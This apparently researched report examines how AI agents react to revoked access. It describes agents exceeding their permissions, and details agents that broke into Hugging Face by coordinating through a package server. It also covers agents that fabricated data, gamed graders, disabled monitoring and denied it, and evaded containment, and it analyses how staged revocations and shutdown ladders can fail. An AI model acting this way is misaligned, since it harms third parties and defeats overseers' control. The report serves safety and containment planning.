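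Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, as Lim and Neo quote it, mentions "rare instances of attempts to circumvent restrictions" while pursuing some version of the user's goal. In one, the model got around a security check that blocked it from using a common programming tool. Moonshot reports that its model Kimi K3 can be too proactive when it meets small problems or unclear instructions, and suspects that training on long tasks is the cause.

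OpenAI suspected much the same of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the persistence such a model needs to solve hard problems also makes unwanted actions more likely. According to a commentary on the post in the newsletter thezvi, the model had learned to keep going, and did so when it reached the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and later restored limited access under closer monitoring.

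Three developers each describe a model that treats a barrier as part of the task. This supports the Palisade researchers' explanation for shutdown resistance, which is that training rewards models for finishing tasks. A survival drive fits this behavior much less well, because none of these models was under threat.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehavior by its own agents in September 2026 and had published 19 by 16 October. Some have little to do with access, such as those about notes that models left for later runs or cheating by automated graders. In at least four, the agent lacked something it needed and used a workaround that nobody had authorized.

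Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that tried to get hospital data from a government website. When the site blocked its request, the agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data, although it had questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who says that if the scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time.

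A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test. It used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, which the testers hadn't given it, and justified this by reasoning that the wallet's details were public and the money was "effectively abandoned". The obstacle was a lack of funds rather than a refusal.

The other two cases come from the first batch of reports, summarized in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used exposed credentials without authorization, still couldn't find the figures, and made them up. In the other, several agents had instructions to use only files on their own computers. When they couldn't open one another's files, they uploaded the files to public websites.

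Inventing the figures didn't restore the agent's access, so it isn't circumvention, but it shows that an agent can respond to being blocked by faking the result. If a firm revokes its email agent's token, the agent might report replies it never sent.

In October, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

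### Agents that saw their pages disappear

One case comes much closer to disconnection, and outside researchers and journalists reported it before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents were using a German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the wiki's administrator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent noted the pattern. An agent also made a backup page intended to survive the deletions. Other posts discussed how to preserve information in case individual agents were terminated.

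Here, the agents saw an administrator gradually deleting their pages, worked out what would go next and saved what they could in the meantime. This is noticing in the stronger sense, and it was possible because the removal was gradual. If the administrator had been able to delete every page at once, the agents would have had no pattern to notice and no time to make a copy.

The comparison has limits. The agents had never had permission to use the wiki this way, so the administrator was closing an unpermitted route, not revoking access that an operator had granted. The administrator also had no control over the agents themselves. And because all the agents were already using the wiki to get around restrictions, the case can't show whether the deletions made any of them more inclined to do so.

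### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

An AI agent called Tom complained publicly after losing its ability to edit Wikipedia. It had written and edited articles under the account TomWikiAssist until March 2026, when editors identified it as an AI agent. Gizmodo reports that the editors blocked the account indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval.

Tom could still publish on its own blog. In a 12 March post, it called the block "Fair" because it had been editing on a large scale without approval. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it then objected that editors had questioned "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics, and noted that it could no longer reply on its talk page, where editors discuss an account. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* adds that the agent filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

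It is doubtful how much of this was the agent's own reaction. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* states that a human operator directed the protest. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports only that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he might have suggested that Tom write about the episode. The second account is safer to rely on because it reports what the operator said, and even a suggestion would be enough to explain the posts.

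Tom's blogging about the block was a protest, not a circumvention, because it didn't restore Tom's access. If an agent has to object to losing access, a public complaint under its own name is among the better ways to do it. But the case shows that an agent cut off from one service may still be able to publish elsewhere, and a firm might care a good deal about what its email agent publishes after losing access to the mailbox.

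### Lost access and limits that were always there

The table sorts these cases by how the agent responded and by whether it had previously had what it was now missing.

| Case | What the agent lacked | Had it before? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server notice (Munirathinam) | Permission to proceed | No | Stopped |
| Bot check, Claude's Chrome agent | Entry to a site | No | Stopped |
| Bot check, Skyvern | Entry to a site | No | Retried, or tried an unpermitted route |
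| Strict network policy (*Permission Denied*) | A connection | No | Kept trying, by the same route or others |
| Locked file (Lim and Neo) | Permission to edit | No | Mostly removed the lock or went around it |
| Rejected credential (Lim and Neo) | A working credential | Apparently | Unpermitted route in 1–6% of runs |
| Misconfigured exercise (AISI) | Any solution | No | Tried an unpermitted route |
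| Stalled job, GPT-5.6 Sol | A running job | Unclear | Unpermitted route |
| Hospital data (Forlini) | Entry to a site | No | Unpermitted route |
| Cryptocurrency wallet (Forlini) | Funds | No | Unpermitted route |
| Earnings figures (Forlini) | The figures | No | Unpermitted route, then invented data |
| Other agents' files (Forlini) | Access to the files | No | Unpermitted route |
| German wiki (eSecurity Planet) | Pages under deletion | Yes, without permission | Acted against the removal |
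| Wikipedia block (Gizmodo) | Ability to edit | Yes, without approval | Protested elsewhere |

Very few of these agents had lost access they once had, so most of this evidence is about limits that were in place from the start. The evidence is discouraging for cases where an agent can't tell a revoked credential from an ordinary failure, because agents so often try to fix unexplained failures.

The evidence on agents that understand someone has removed their access is thin and mixed. On the wiki, agents tried to save what they were losing. Tom called its block fair but also complained. DeepSeek went back to a colleague's account knowing that the user's token had been revoked, but it was trying to undo its earlier mistake at the user's prompting.

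### Why published cases can't give a rate

OpenAI's reports describe many cases of agents taking unpermitted routes, but this doesn't show that agents usually take them. The reports leave out cases in which an agent is refused, reports the refusal and waits, because nothing happens in them that is worth publishing. Readers therefore can't tell how many of those cases there were.

We can't tell from the published reports how often agents get around denied permissions. Suppose a developer publishes 10 cases. That is one in a thousand if its agents met 10,000 denials over the same period, but one in a million if they met 10 million. If the developer caught only a tenth of the cases, the true rate is ten times higher in either scenario.

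Such incidents are hard to detect in practice. According to Forlini, OpenAI disclosed four June incidents in October, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. If an agent gets around a block and finishes the task cleanly, its user has little reason to check how. So the record leaves out agents that behaved well, and probably also many that misbehaved without causing trouble.

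Developers then choose what to release. OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover events like those on the German wiki. METR's catalog lists 44 incidents. METR took 24 of them from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference is more likely to reflect how many incidents each company described in enough detail to use than how badly its agents behaved. METR picked another 18 from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting, and says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

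Published cases can't show whether losing access provokes agents more than a standing limit does. Agents probably encounter locked files and blocked websites far more often than they lose a credential mid-task, so most published cases would involve standing limits even if a revocation were much more likely to make an agent look for another way in.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* could report rates because it covered every session in its sample, including uneventful ones. Across 8,600 real coding sessions, it found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. But these figures are per session, and most sessions may never have involved a denied permission. To learn how agents respond to disconnection, a developer would have to find every session in which a credential stopped working partway through, record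 whether the agent could tell why, and count both the agents that stopped and those that didn't.

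## The OpenAI agents that regained access in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days earlier, OpenAI had revoked its agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used to get online. This is the most detailed published case of agents regaining access after an operator removed it. It would strongly support the worry about partial revocation if the agents that got back in were the ones OpenAI had cut off and they had noticed losing access.

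### How the agents first got online

OpenAI trained and tested these agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access, and intended most runs to have no contact with one another. The agents could install software from a package server inside the company, and that server could reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on the server asking any other agent with the missing file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the server.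 By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through the server, partly by sharing what they knew there.

These agents were stuck on tasks they had no permitted way to finish, but nobody had taken anything from them. Most of the agents in OpenAI's other published cases were also stuck on such tasks.

A team at OpenAI saw some of the messaging and internet use in late May. But the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know how significant it was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

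On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server and created accounts of their own. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents kept using the server heavily for another week, until they brought it down late on 4 July.

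### The return on 8 July

On 5 July, responders found an account that nobody had authorized and other signs that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had brought up a new server, which wiped the message board. They also stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the route to administrator access and restricted the requests that agents could send. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use the new server. The changes partially revoked access for any runs still going, while later runs started under stricter limits.

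OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, and the earliest in their data began at about 21:00 UTC. Just after midnight, an agent reached an outside website. By the following afternoon, agents were using a different method to exchange messages through the new server, which had been in use for less than three days.

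The main message board began that night with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent had noticed that other agents were using the same server, so it left the request where they might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

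On 10 July, one of the OpenAI agents found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were runs of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Later removals

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. The remaining agents continued the attack and collected more credentials and copied source code over the next day, but activity fell sharply. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13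 July.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. It revoked their keys, locked them out of its infrastructure and asked a cloud provider to close an outside sandbox the agents had been working from. The last action it recovered took place at 14:14 UTC, according to a company summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI had not yet discovered that the agents were its own.

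On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server. They created a working administrator credential using material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server anyone could read. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In the meantime, agents took control of a group of OpenAI's machines and created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

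On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It also disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and at first blocked all outbound network access for runs in that research environment. When it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

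By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version it had missed.

### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns of behavior:

- cheating to get a better score;
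- persisting with tasks that seem impossible;
- communicating without permission;
- adopting goals from other agents.

Persistence seems to have had the most influence on which agents used the board. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

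According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved by the intended method. OpenAI's lower figure could be consistent with this estimate, because OpenAI's grader didn't check which method a model had used and so may have counted some of these tasks as solved.

The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents were trying to satisfy. Most of them already had the right answer through cheating and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read that the grader would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so many spent days looking for a way to satisfy it.

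Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox and inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels carefully, but both accounts describe agents that were trying to pass a test.

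The agents also influenced one another. One recognized that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. Others refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but over 90% of the agents already established on the board took part.

OpenAI describes the agents' situation as "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did so. One reasoned that there was no user to tell. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, so an agent with a revoked credential would have an acceptable option.

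OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behavior in training. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do it, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task, which made similar behavior more likely in future.

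This may be OpenAI's most important finding for disconnection, because a model that has been rewarded for working around missing access may also try to work around a revoked credential.

But the research model was unusual. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and ran it without many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. OpenAI later found in a test that adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. This result may come from another model, because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model by then. Still, an office email agent with ordinary safeguards is probably far less likely to do what the research model did.

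### A reaction or a learned habit

Nearly all the runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began on 7 July or later, after OpenAI had wiped the agents' old message board. New runs don't remember earlier ones, so these agents could have known about the removal only from traces on the new server or from something the model had learned in training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's attempt to stop the messaging had only partly worked because the agents "proved to be persistent", which misleadingly suggests that the same agents lost their message board and built another.

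The agents didn't act as if they were replacing something they had lost. The agent that founded the main board spent seven hours exploring what it could do on the server before it thought of writing to other agents. One agent that later found the board reacted with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

A habit from training is a more likely explanation. The research model was in training while the earlier board and internet routes were open, so its agents could have earned rewards by using them. A new run might then look for similar routes even if it had no sign that OpenAI had closed the old ones. OpenAI thinks training probably made it easier for the agents to come up with the idea of a message board. Its researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising such boards in several forms since at least May.

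A capable agent might also have found the new routes from scratch after hours without progress. The published evidence can't rule this out, but either explanation fits the 93% figure better than a reaction to revocation does. All these runs faced the same stricter server, so if its restrictions had provoked the agents, those with solvable tasks should have appeared on the board much more often. Some of them may have finished before they had time to find the board, but even then, the others kept looking because their tasks were unfinished.

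The table shows which runs lost access at each point and which had it afterward.

| Date | What ended | Runs that lost access | Runs that had access afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Shared credential, message board and known routes to the internet | Runs already under way | New runs, from 8 July |
| 12 July | Many runs, for unknown reasons | The runs that stopped | Runs that hadn't stopped |
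| 13 July | Access to Hugging Face and the outside sandbox | Runs still in the attack | None known |
| 19–29 July | The test, then all use of the research model | All runs of the test and the model | None known |

The published accounts don't show the same run losing access and then regaining it in any of these cases. The administrator access of 19 July isn't in the table because no known removal came before it. The later agents found useful material and used it. They weren't responding to anything OpenAI had done about the agents that took control of the new server on 13 July, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed that takeover.

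OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach the internet through the new server at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the server came online. These attempts are the best candidate for an immediate reaction to the removal. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents responsible had been running before the removal. If they had, they would have been trying to regain a route they had just lost, but the attempts could equally have come from new runs following a habit.

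The most useful evidence would come from agents that were running when OpenAI revoked their credentials on 5 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the new server came online, and it was from the agent that first gained administrator access in June. OpenAI had set their investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Without transcripts from 5 July, nobody outside the company can tell whether those agents noticed the removal or, if they did, how they responded.

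Even if the agents of 8 July were following a habit, operators have good reason to worry, because an agent with such a habit may work around a revocation without recognizing it as one. Hiding the removal from the agent wouldn't help, and removing all access at once on 5 July wouldn't have stopped runs that began two days later with a usable route.

### Agents that noticed they had lost access

Some agents did lose access while they were running, when Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues describe three that noticed:

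- One found that a token no longer worked and considered making a new one. It didn't have the access it needed to do so, and decided to wait.
- Another was getting errors from a service it had been using. It guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.
- The last found that a Hugging Face credential had become invalid, and posted a message telling the other agents.

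None of the agents appears to have concluded that somebody was shutting it out. They noticed only that a token or service had stopped working. One thought its token had expired, and the email agent might interpret its own error the same way. This is striking because these agents were taking part in a break-in and had good reason to expect the owner to try to stop them.

The agents' mild responses don't show that they accepted the removal. The agent that considered making a new token had no way to make one, and nothing suggests that it would have refrained if it could. The agent that reported the invalid credential wasn't trying to get around the removal, although its message could have saved others from wasting time on a credential that no longer worked.

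Three examples can't show how agents usually respond, and Wijk and colleagues don't say how many agents noticed the cutoff. Their investigation ended with that day's events, so they couldn't see whether the agents that waited tried something else later. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. They found that its analysis often favored the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't check all of it by hand.

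Their sample is also limited because they received transcripts mainly from agents that had interacted with the message board. Agents that found a route closed and stopped would mostly be missing. If OpenAI launched 20,000 runs, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them.

The agents began attacking OpenAI's own systems again on 13 July, before Hugging Face had finished cutting off their access. OpenAI's timeline shows agents preparing an attack on the package server by 03:06 UTC that day and holding administrator credentials by 08:46. Hugging Face was still recording their actions more than five hours later. This timing suggests that the cutoff did not prompt the renewed attacks, although some agents may have lost individual keys earlier.

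Some agents may have prepared to keep their access before anyone removed it. noze's breakdown lists "persistence", which in computer security means securing a way back in, among the actions of 13 July. Agents had also created spare administrator accounts on OpenAI's server in June. Human attackers routinely do the same, so this doesn't show that the agents had seen signs that their access would be removed, though a spare account is useful after a removal either way.

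The published accounts give less detail about events after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues mention a later group of agents that rediscovered the message board and adopted some of its customs, but that group was outside their scope. OpenAI's report describes how the company stopped the runs from 19 July, but it mentions no agent reacting to the shutdown and doesn't say whether anyone looked for such reactions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

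### Agents that gave up their own runs

Many of the agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or ruin their chance of finishing their task, because the results might help other agents. If they had been trying to survive, they should have avoided those risks. One agent asked whether anyone could deliberately cause a particular kind of crash that seemed to repair a broken task. Another volunteered to try but never reported back, and its transcript ends soon after the attempt. The other agents then warned against repeating the attempt.

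An agent organizing a similar experiment told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". The volunteer believed the grader would disqualify it anyway, and agreed. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, worried that ending its run early would waste its own chance. Other agents urged it on, and it decided that its prospects were probably already near zero, which made the "sacrifice rational".

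This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, but it doesn't show that the agents placed no value on continuing. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, reasoning that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. Another called off a risky experiment because the benefit was too small to justify the risk of failing its own task. Many volunteers also had little budget left, so they had less to lose, and some agreed only under pressure from other agents.

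The pattern fits the view that agents preserve themselves in order to finish a task. An agent that still hoped to pass had a reason to keep going, while one that thought it had already failed could help the others more by taking a risk. Bostrom's point about copies also applies, because other runs could continue the work.

The agents did take care to preserve that work. They saved notes on the message board in case their sandboxes crashed. When the agent that founded the main board was running low on budget, it handed its findings to a new run that had the same task and much more budget left. The new run then coordinated hundreds of other agents.

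## Whether to cut all access at once

If an administrator revokes the email agent's mailbox token and leaves the rest for later, the error can alert the agent, which can then use its remaining access to act before the next removal. Removing all access at once gives the agent no warning and leaves it no access or time to act. NHI Management Group, an industry group concerned with the accounts that software uses, similarly advises people shutting down continuously running agents to assume there are several active paths and "cut them all, not just the most visible one".

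This argument holds even if agents rarely get around disconnection, as long as there is some chance that one will and a full stop does little damage compared with the harm. The most important condition is that the agent's process ends no later than the first removal the agent could observe; the removals don't all have to happen in the same second. Operators who revoke a credential, then block a network path, then end the process have the order backward. If they end the process first, that run can't observe anything that follows, and they can revoke its credentials at their own pace.

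Operators sometimes can't cut all access at once. The process may run on a supplier's machines, the agent may have scheduled jobs that will keep using its credentials after it stops, or other runs may hold the same credentials. When access has to be removed in stages, the timing of the removals matters a great deal.

### Five routes, ten minutes apart

Suppose the email agent has five routes to the outside world: its mailbox, the cloud files, a chat account, a browser and an administration page that issues tokens. It needs 15 minutes to open a new route, and at least one working route during that time. The administrator closes the five routes ten minutes apart, starting at minute 0, and leaves the process running until the end.

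If the agent notices the first removal and immediately starts setting up new routes, it has one at minute 15, when three of the original five are still open, and can have another at minute 30. When the administrator closes the last route on the list at minute 40, the agent still has two that aren't on it.

The agent can succeed even if it doesn't react to the first removal. If it takes the first error for an expired token and starts only after the second removal, it finishes at minute 25. If it starts after the third, it finishes at minute 35. Only an agent that waits for the fourth removal, at minute 30, is too late. To be sure of finishing first, the administrator would have to leave less than 3 minutes and 45 seconds between removals. If the agent needed one minute instead of 15, no one could work through a list of consoles fast enough, and the firm would need a script.

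The order of removals can matter as much as their speed. If the agent can open new routes only through the administration page, closing that page first stops it from opening more, however long the other four removals take.

Closing all five together leaves the agent no time to react and no remaining access to use. But a cut that looks simultaneous to the administrator may not be. Okta, which sells identity management software, tells customers that the "kill switch" in its product for AI agents is manual and requires disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorizes it. The agent then can't get new tokens, but those it already has keep working until they expire, unless someone revokes them too. If one of them lasts another hour, the agent has more time than the slow, staged removal gave it.

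There may also be a sixth route that nobody knows about, such as an employee's password that the agent copied from a cloud file last week. If the administrator closes the other five together but leaves the process running, the agent sees them all fail at once. That is a much clearer sign of disconnection than one failed token, and the agent still has a working route and no deadline for using it. In this one respect, the sudden cut is worse than the gradual one. Ending the process as well stops this agent, but another run that knows the password can still use it.

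### How defenders remove human intruders

Security teams faced this problem with human intruders long before they faced it with AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cybersecurity Officials from U.S., U.K., Australia, Canada and New Zealand* (2020) summarizes joint advice from the five countries' cybersecurity agencies on mistakes that organizations make after a break-in. One is to start fixing the affected systems too early, which lets the intruder notice and change tactics. Another is to reset passwords at the first alarm, since the intruder probably has several. A third is to block the intruder's servers too soon, because defenders then lose sight of what the intruder is doing.

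CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US government agencies and based on a NIST incident guide, says that some intruders watch the defenders' response and "shift their methods to evade detection and containment". It tells agencies to avoid "tipping off" an attacker, for example by warning the users of affected machines by phone rather than email. It also acknowledges that waiting leaves the intruder in the network while defenders work out how far the break-in extends.

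The most detailed example followed the SolarWinds break-ins, in which Russian state-sponsored intruders got into many organizations' networks. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* aims to reduce the chance that an intruder keeps a foothold (Goldstein, 2021, *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*). An agency following it first finds out what the intruder could have reached, then cuts its entire network off from the internet. The slow work starts only after that and follows a fixed order. The agency resets the account behind the network's login tickets twice, then removes malicious software, rebuilds machines and changes every password and key. It reconnects when its leaders are confident in the result.

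This procedure has stages, but the intruder can't exploit them because the first step closes the internet connection that all the others depend on. An operator can copy this design by first stopping the agent's process, or by first closing a single gateway that all its tool calls pass through.

Australia's guidance on removing intruders has recently moved away from insisting that everything happen at once. An earlier rule, copied in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1732*, called for organizations to do all their repair work, as far as possible, "during the same planned outage". Since September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) has called for them to coordinate and sequence the work so that intruders have few chances to get back in, while weighing the risk to their operations. This allows a staged removal where one big outage would do too much damage. The manual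 also calls for organizations to plan the work on systems separate from the ones the intruder has entered, and to keep watching afterward until they have good evidence that the intruder hasn't returned.

The agencies' advice is sensible, but it is weak evidence of how often even human intruders change their methods after a partial eviction. The agencies are passing on what they have learned from experience, without a count or a comparison, and CISA says only that some adversaries "may" behave this way.

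### An agent compared with an intruder

The comparison with intruders holds best for credentials and secrecy. Like an intruder, an agent may hold credentials its operators don't know about. OpenAI's agents had created spare administrator accounts before anyone tried to remove them in July. An agent may also be able to read the defenders' messages, as in Anthropic's blackmail study, so the Australian advice to do the planning on a separate system applies unchanged.

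In other respects an agent is easier to deal with than a human intruder. Operators can stop an agent completely by ending its process, while a person who has been locked out can keep thinking about how to get back in. Unlike a person, a new run of the same model doesn't remember the eviction. Many models also obey a clear order to stop, which a human intruder would ignore.

Agents may also be slower than human intruders to understand that they are being cut off. A human intruder knows that the network's owner will try to remove them, but none of the agents known to have noticed Hugging Face's cutoff seems to have recognized what it was. This somewhat weakens the case for secrecy.

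An AI agent works faster than a human intruder, so watching it quietly for a long time, as might suit a patient intruder, could allow more damage. Cutting off an agent also interrupts the useful work it does for the organization, whereas an intruder does none.

### What a full stop costs

Suppose a full stop causes 10 units of harm, in lost work and staff time, and a failed containment causes 1,000. Suppose also that the full stop always works, and that a partial revocation causes no harm unless the agent gets around it. If the agent does so with probability p, the partial revocation causes 1,000p units of harm on average, so the full stop causes less harm when p exceeds 1%.

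That is a low bar. In Lim and Neo's test, agents with a rejected credential used a colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. But few episodes of that kind would do 1,000 worth of damage, and the threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Full stop pays once the chance of circumvention exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Failed containment costs only 50 | 20% |
| Full stop interrupts important work and costs 100 | 10% |
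| Operators can pause and resume the agent, so a full stop costs 2 | 0.2% |
| Partial revocation itself costs 4 | 0.6% |
| Full stop fails 3% of the time | 4% |

As the last row shows, a full stop that can fail is worth the loss of 10 only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than one percentage point. If the agent's secret sixth route would defeat both kinds of disconnection equally often, the full stop has no advantage.

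False alarms further weaken the case for cutting all access at once, because each one triggers a full stop that wasn't needed. Suppose a full stop does 10 units of harm, a failed disconnection does 1,000, and a misbehaving agent gets around a partial revocation 10% of the time. If there are 200 alarms and one in 20 is correct, stopping everything on every alarm does 2,000 units of harm. Partial revocation is better, because it fails in one of the ten real cases and does 1,000. If one alarm in five is correct, partial revocation fails in four of the 40 real cases and does 4,000, so the full stop is better. More accurate detection therefore strengthens the case for a full stop, because fewer stops are wasted on agents that are behaving properly.

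The harm from interrupting an agent's work is hard to estimate in advance. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer files may leave some in both places and some in neither. In its SolarWinds guidance, CISA tells agencies to work out which critical functions an eviction could disrupt before they start one. An operator who did the same would have a realistic figure to use in place of the 10.

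A sudden stop can also destroy evidence. CISA recommends copying a machine's memory and disk during containment, and the Australian manual warns that switching off a system could destroy data an investigation needs. This problem is fairly easy to solve for an AI agent, because the most useful evidence is the text the agent read and wrote, which operators can store where the agent can't reach it. They can also freeze the machine instead of switching it off, which stops the agent but keeps the machine's memory intact.

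The best reason to delay is that operators may learn something by watching the agent. CISA describes moving an intruder into a sandbox to study what they do, though it reserves this for experienced teams. It also describes planting fake accounts and data that raise an alarm when anyone touches them. A firm could similarly leave a fake password among the email agent's cloud files. If the agent tried to use it, the firm would learn that the agent tries to get around limits on its access, without putting a real account at risk. The Australian manual allows defenders to let an intrusion continue only in limited circumstances, for a short period, and after taking legal advice and consulting the system's owner.

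Watching a misbehaving agent before cutting its access gives the misuse time to continue, as it did for another week when OpenAI let its agents carry on in June. Operators can still watch first and then remove all access at once. The worst policy is to remove one credential and then wait to see what happens, because the removal warns the agent while it still has other access.

### The escalation ladder

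For each rung of their ladder of ways to stop an AI system, Colgan and colleagues give an actor and a reason it could fail:

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or credential revocation | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
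| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network and data center companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

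In one illustration, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. The firm's monitoring doesn't detect the intrusions because the agent supplies false logs. The firm can't revoke all of the agent's access because the agent has created credentials under the firm's billing account, and no complete list of them exists. The model's developer can't help because the license gives the developer no control over the firm's version.

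Cutting the power wouldn't be quick either. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do it quickly today, and that if the companies involved refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

They also point out that several rungs may fail together for the same reason. A capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown or corrupt the software that would carry it out, so an adversarial system would try to cause all of these failures at once.

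Escalating gradually sacrifices surprise and gives an agent time to defeat the next step. An agent with notice could cause nearly every failure in the right-hand column. If it sees its credentials revoked at rung 2, it has a reason to get a copy running elsewhere before rung 3, and if it expects rung 6, it has a reason to look for computers abroad. But an operator who jumped straight to the top rung would be blacking out a data center over an agent that a single command might have stopped.

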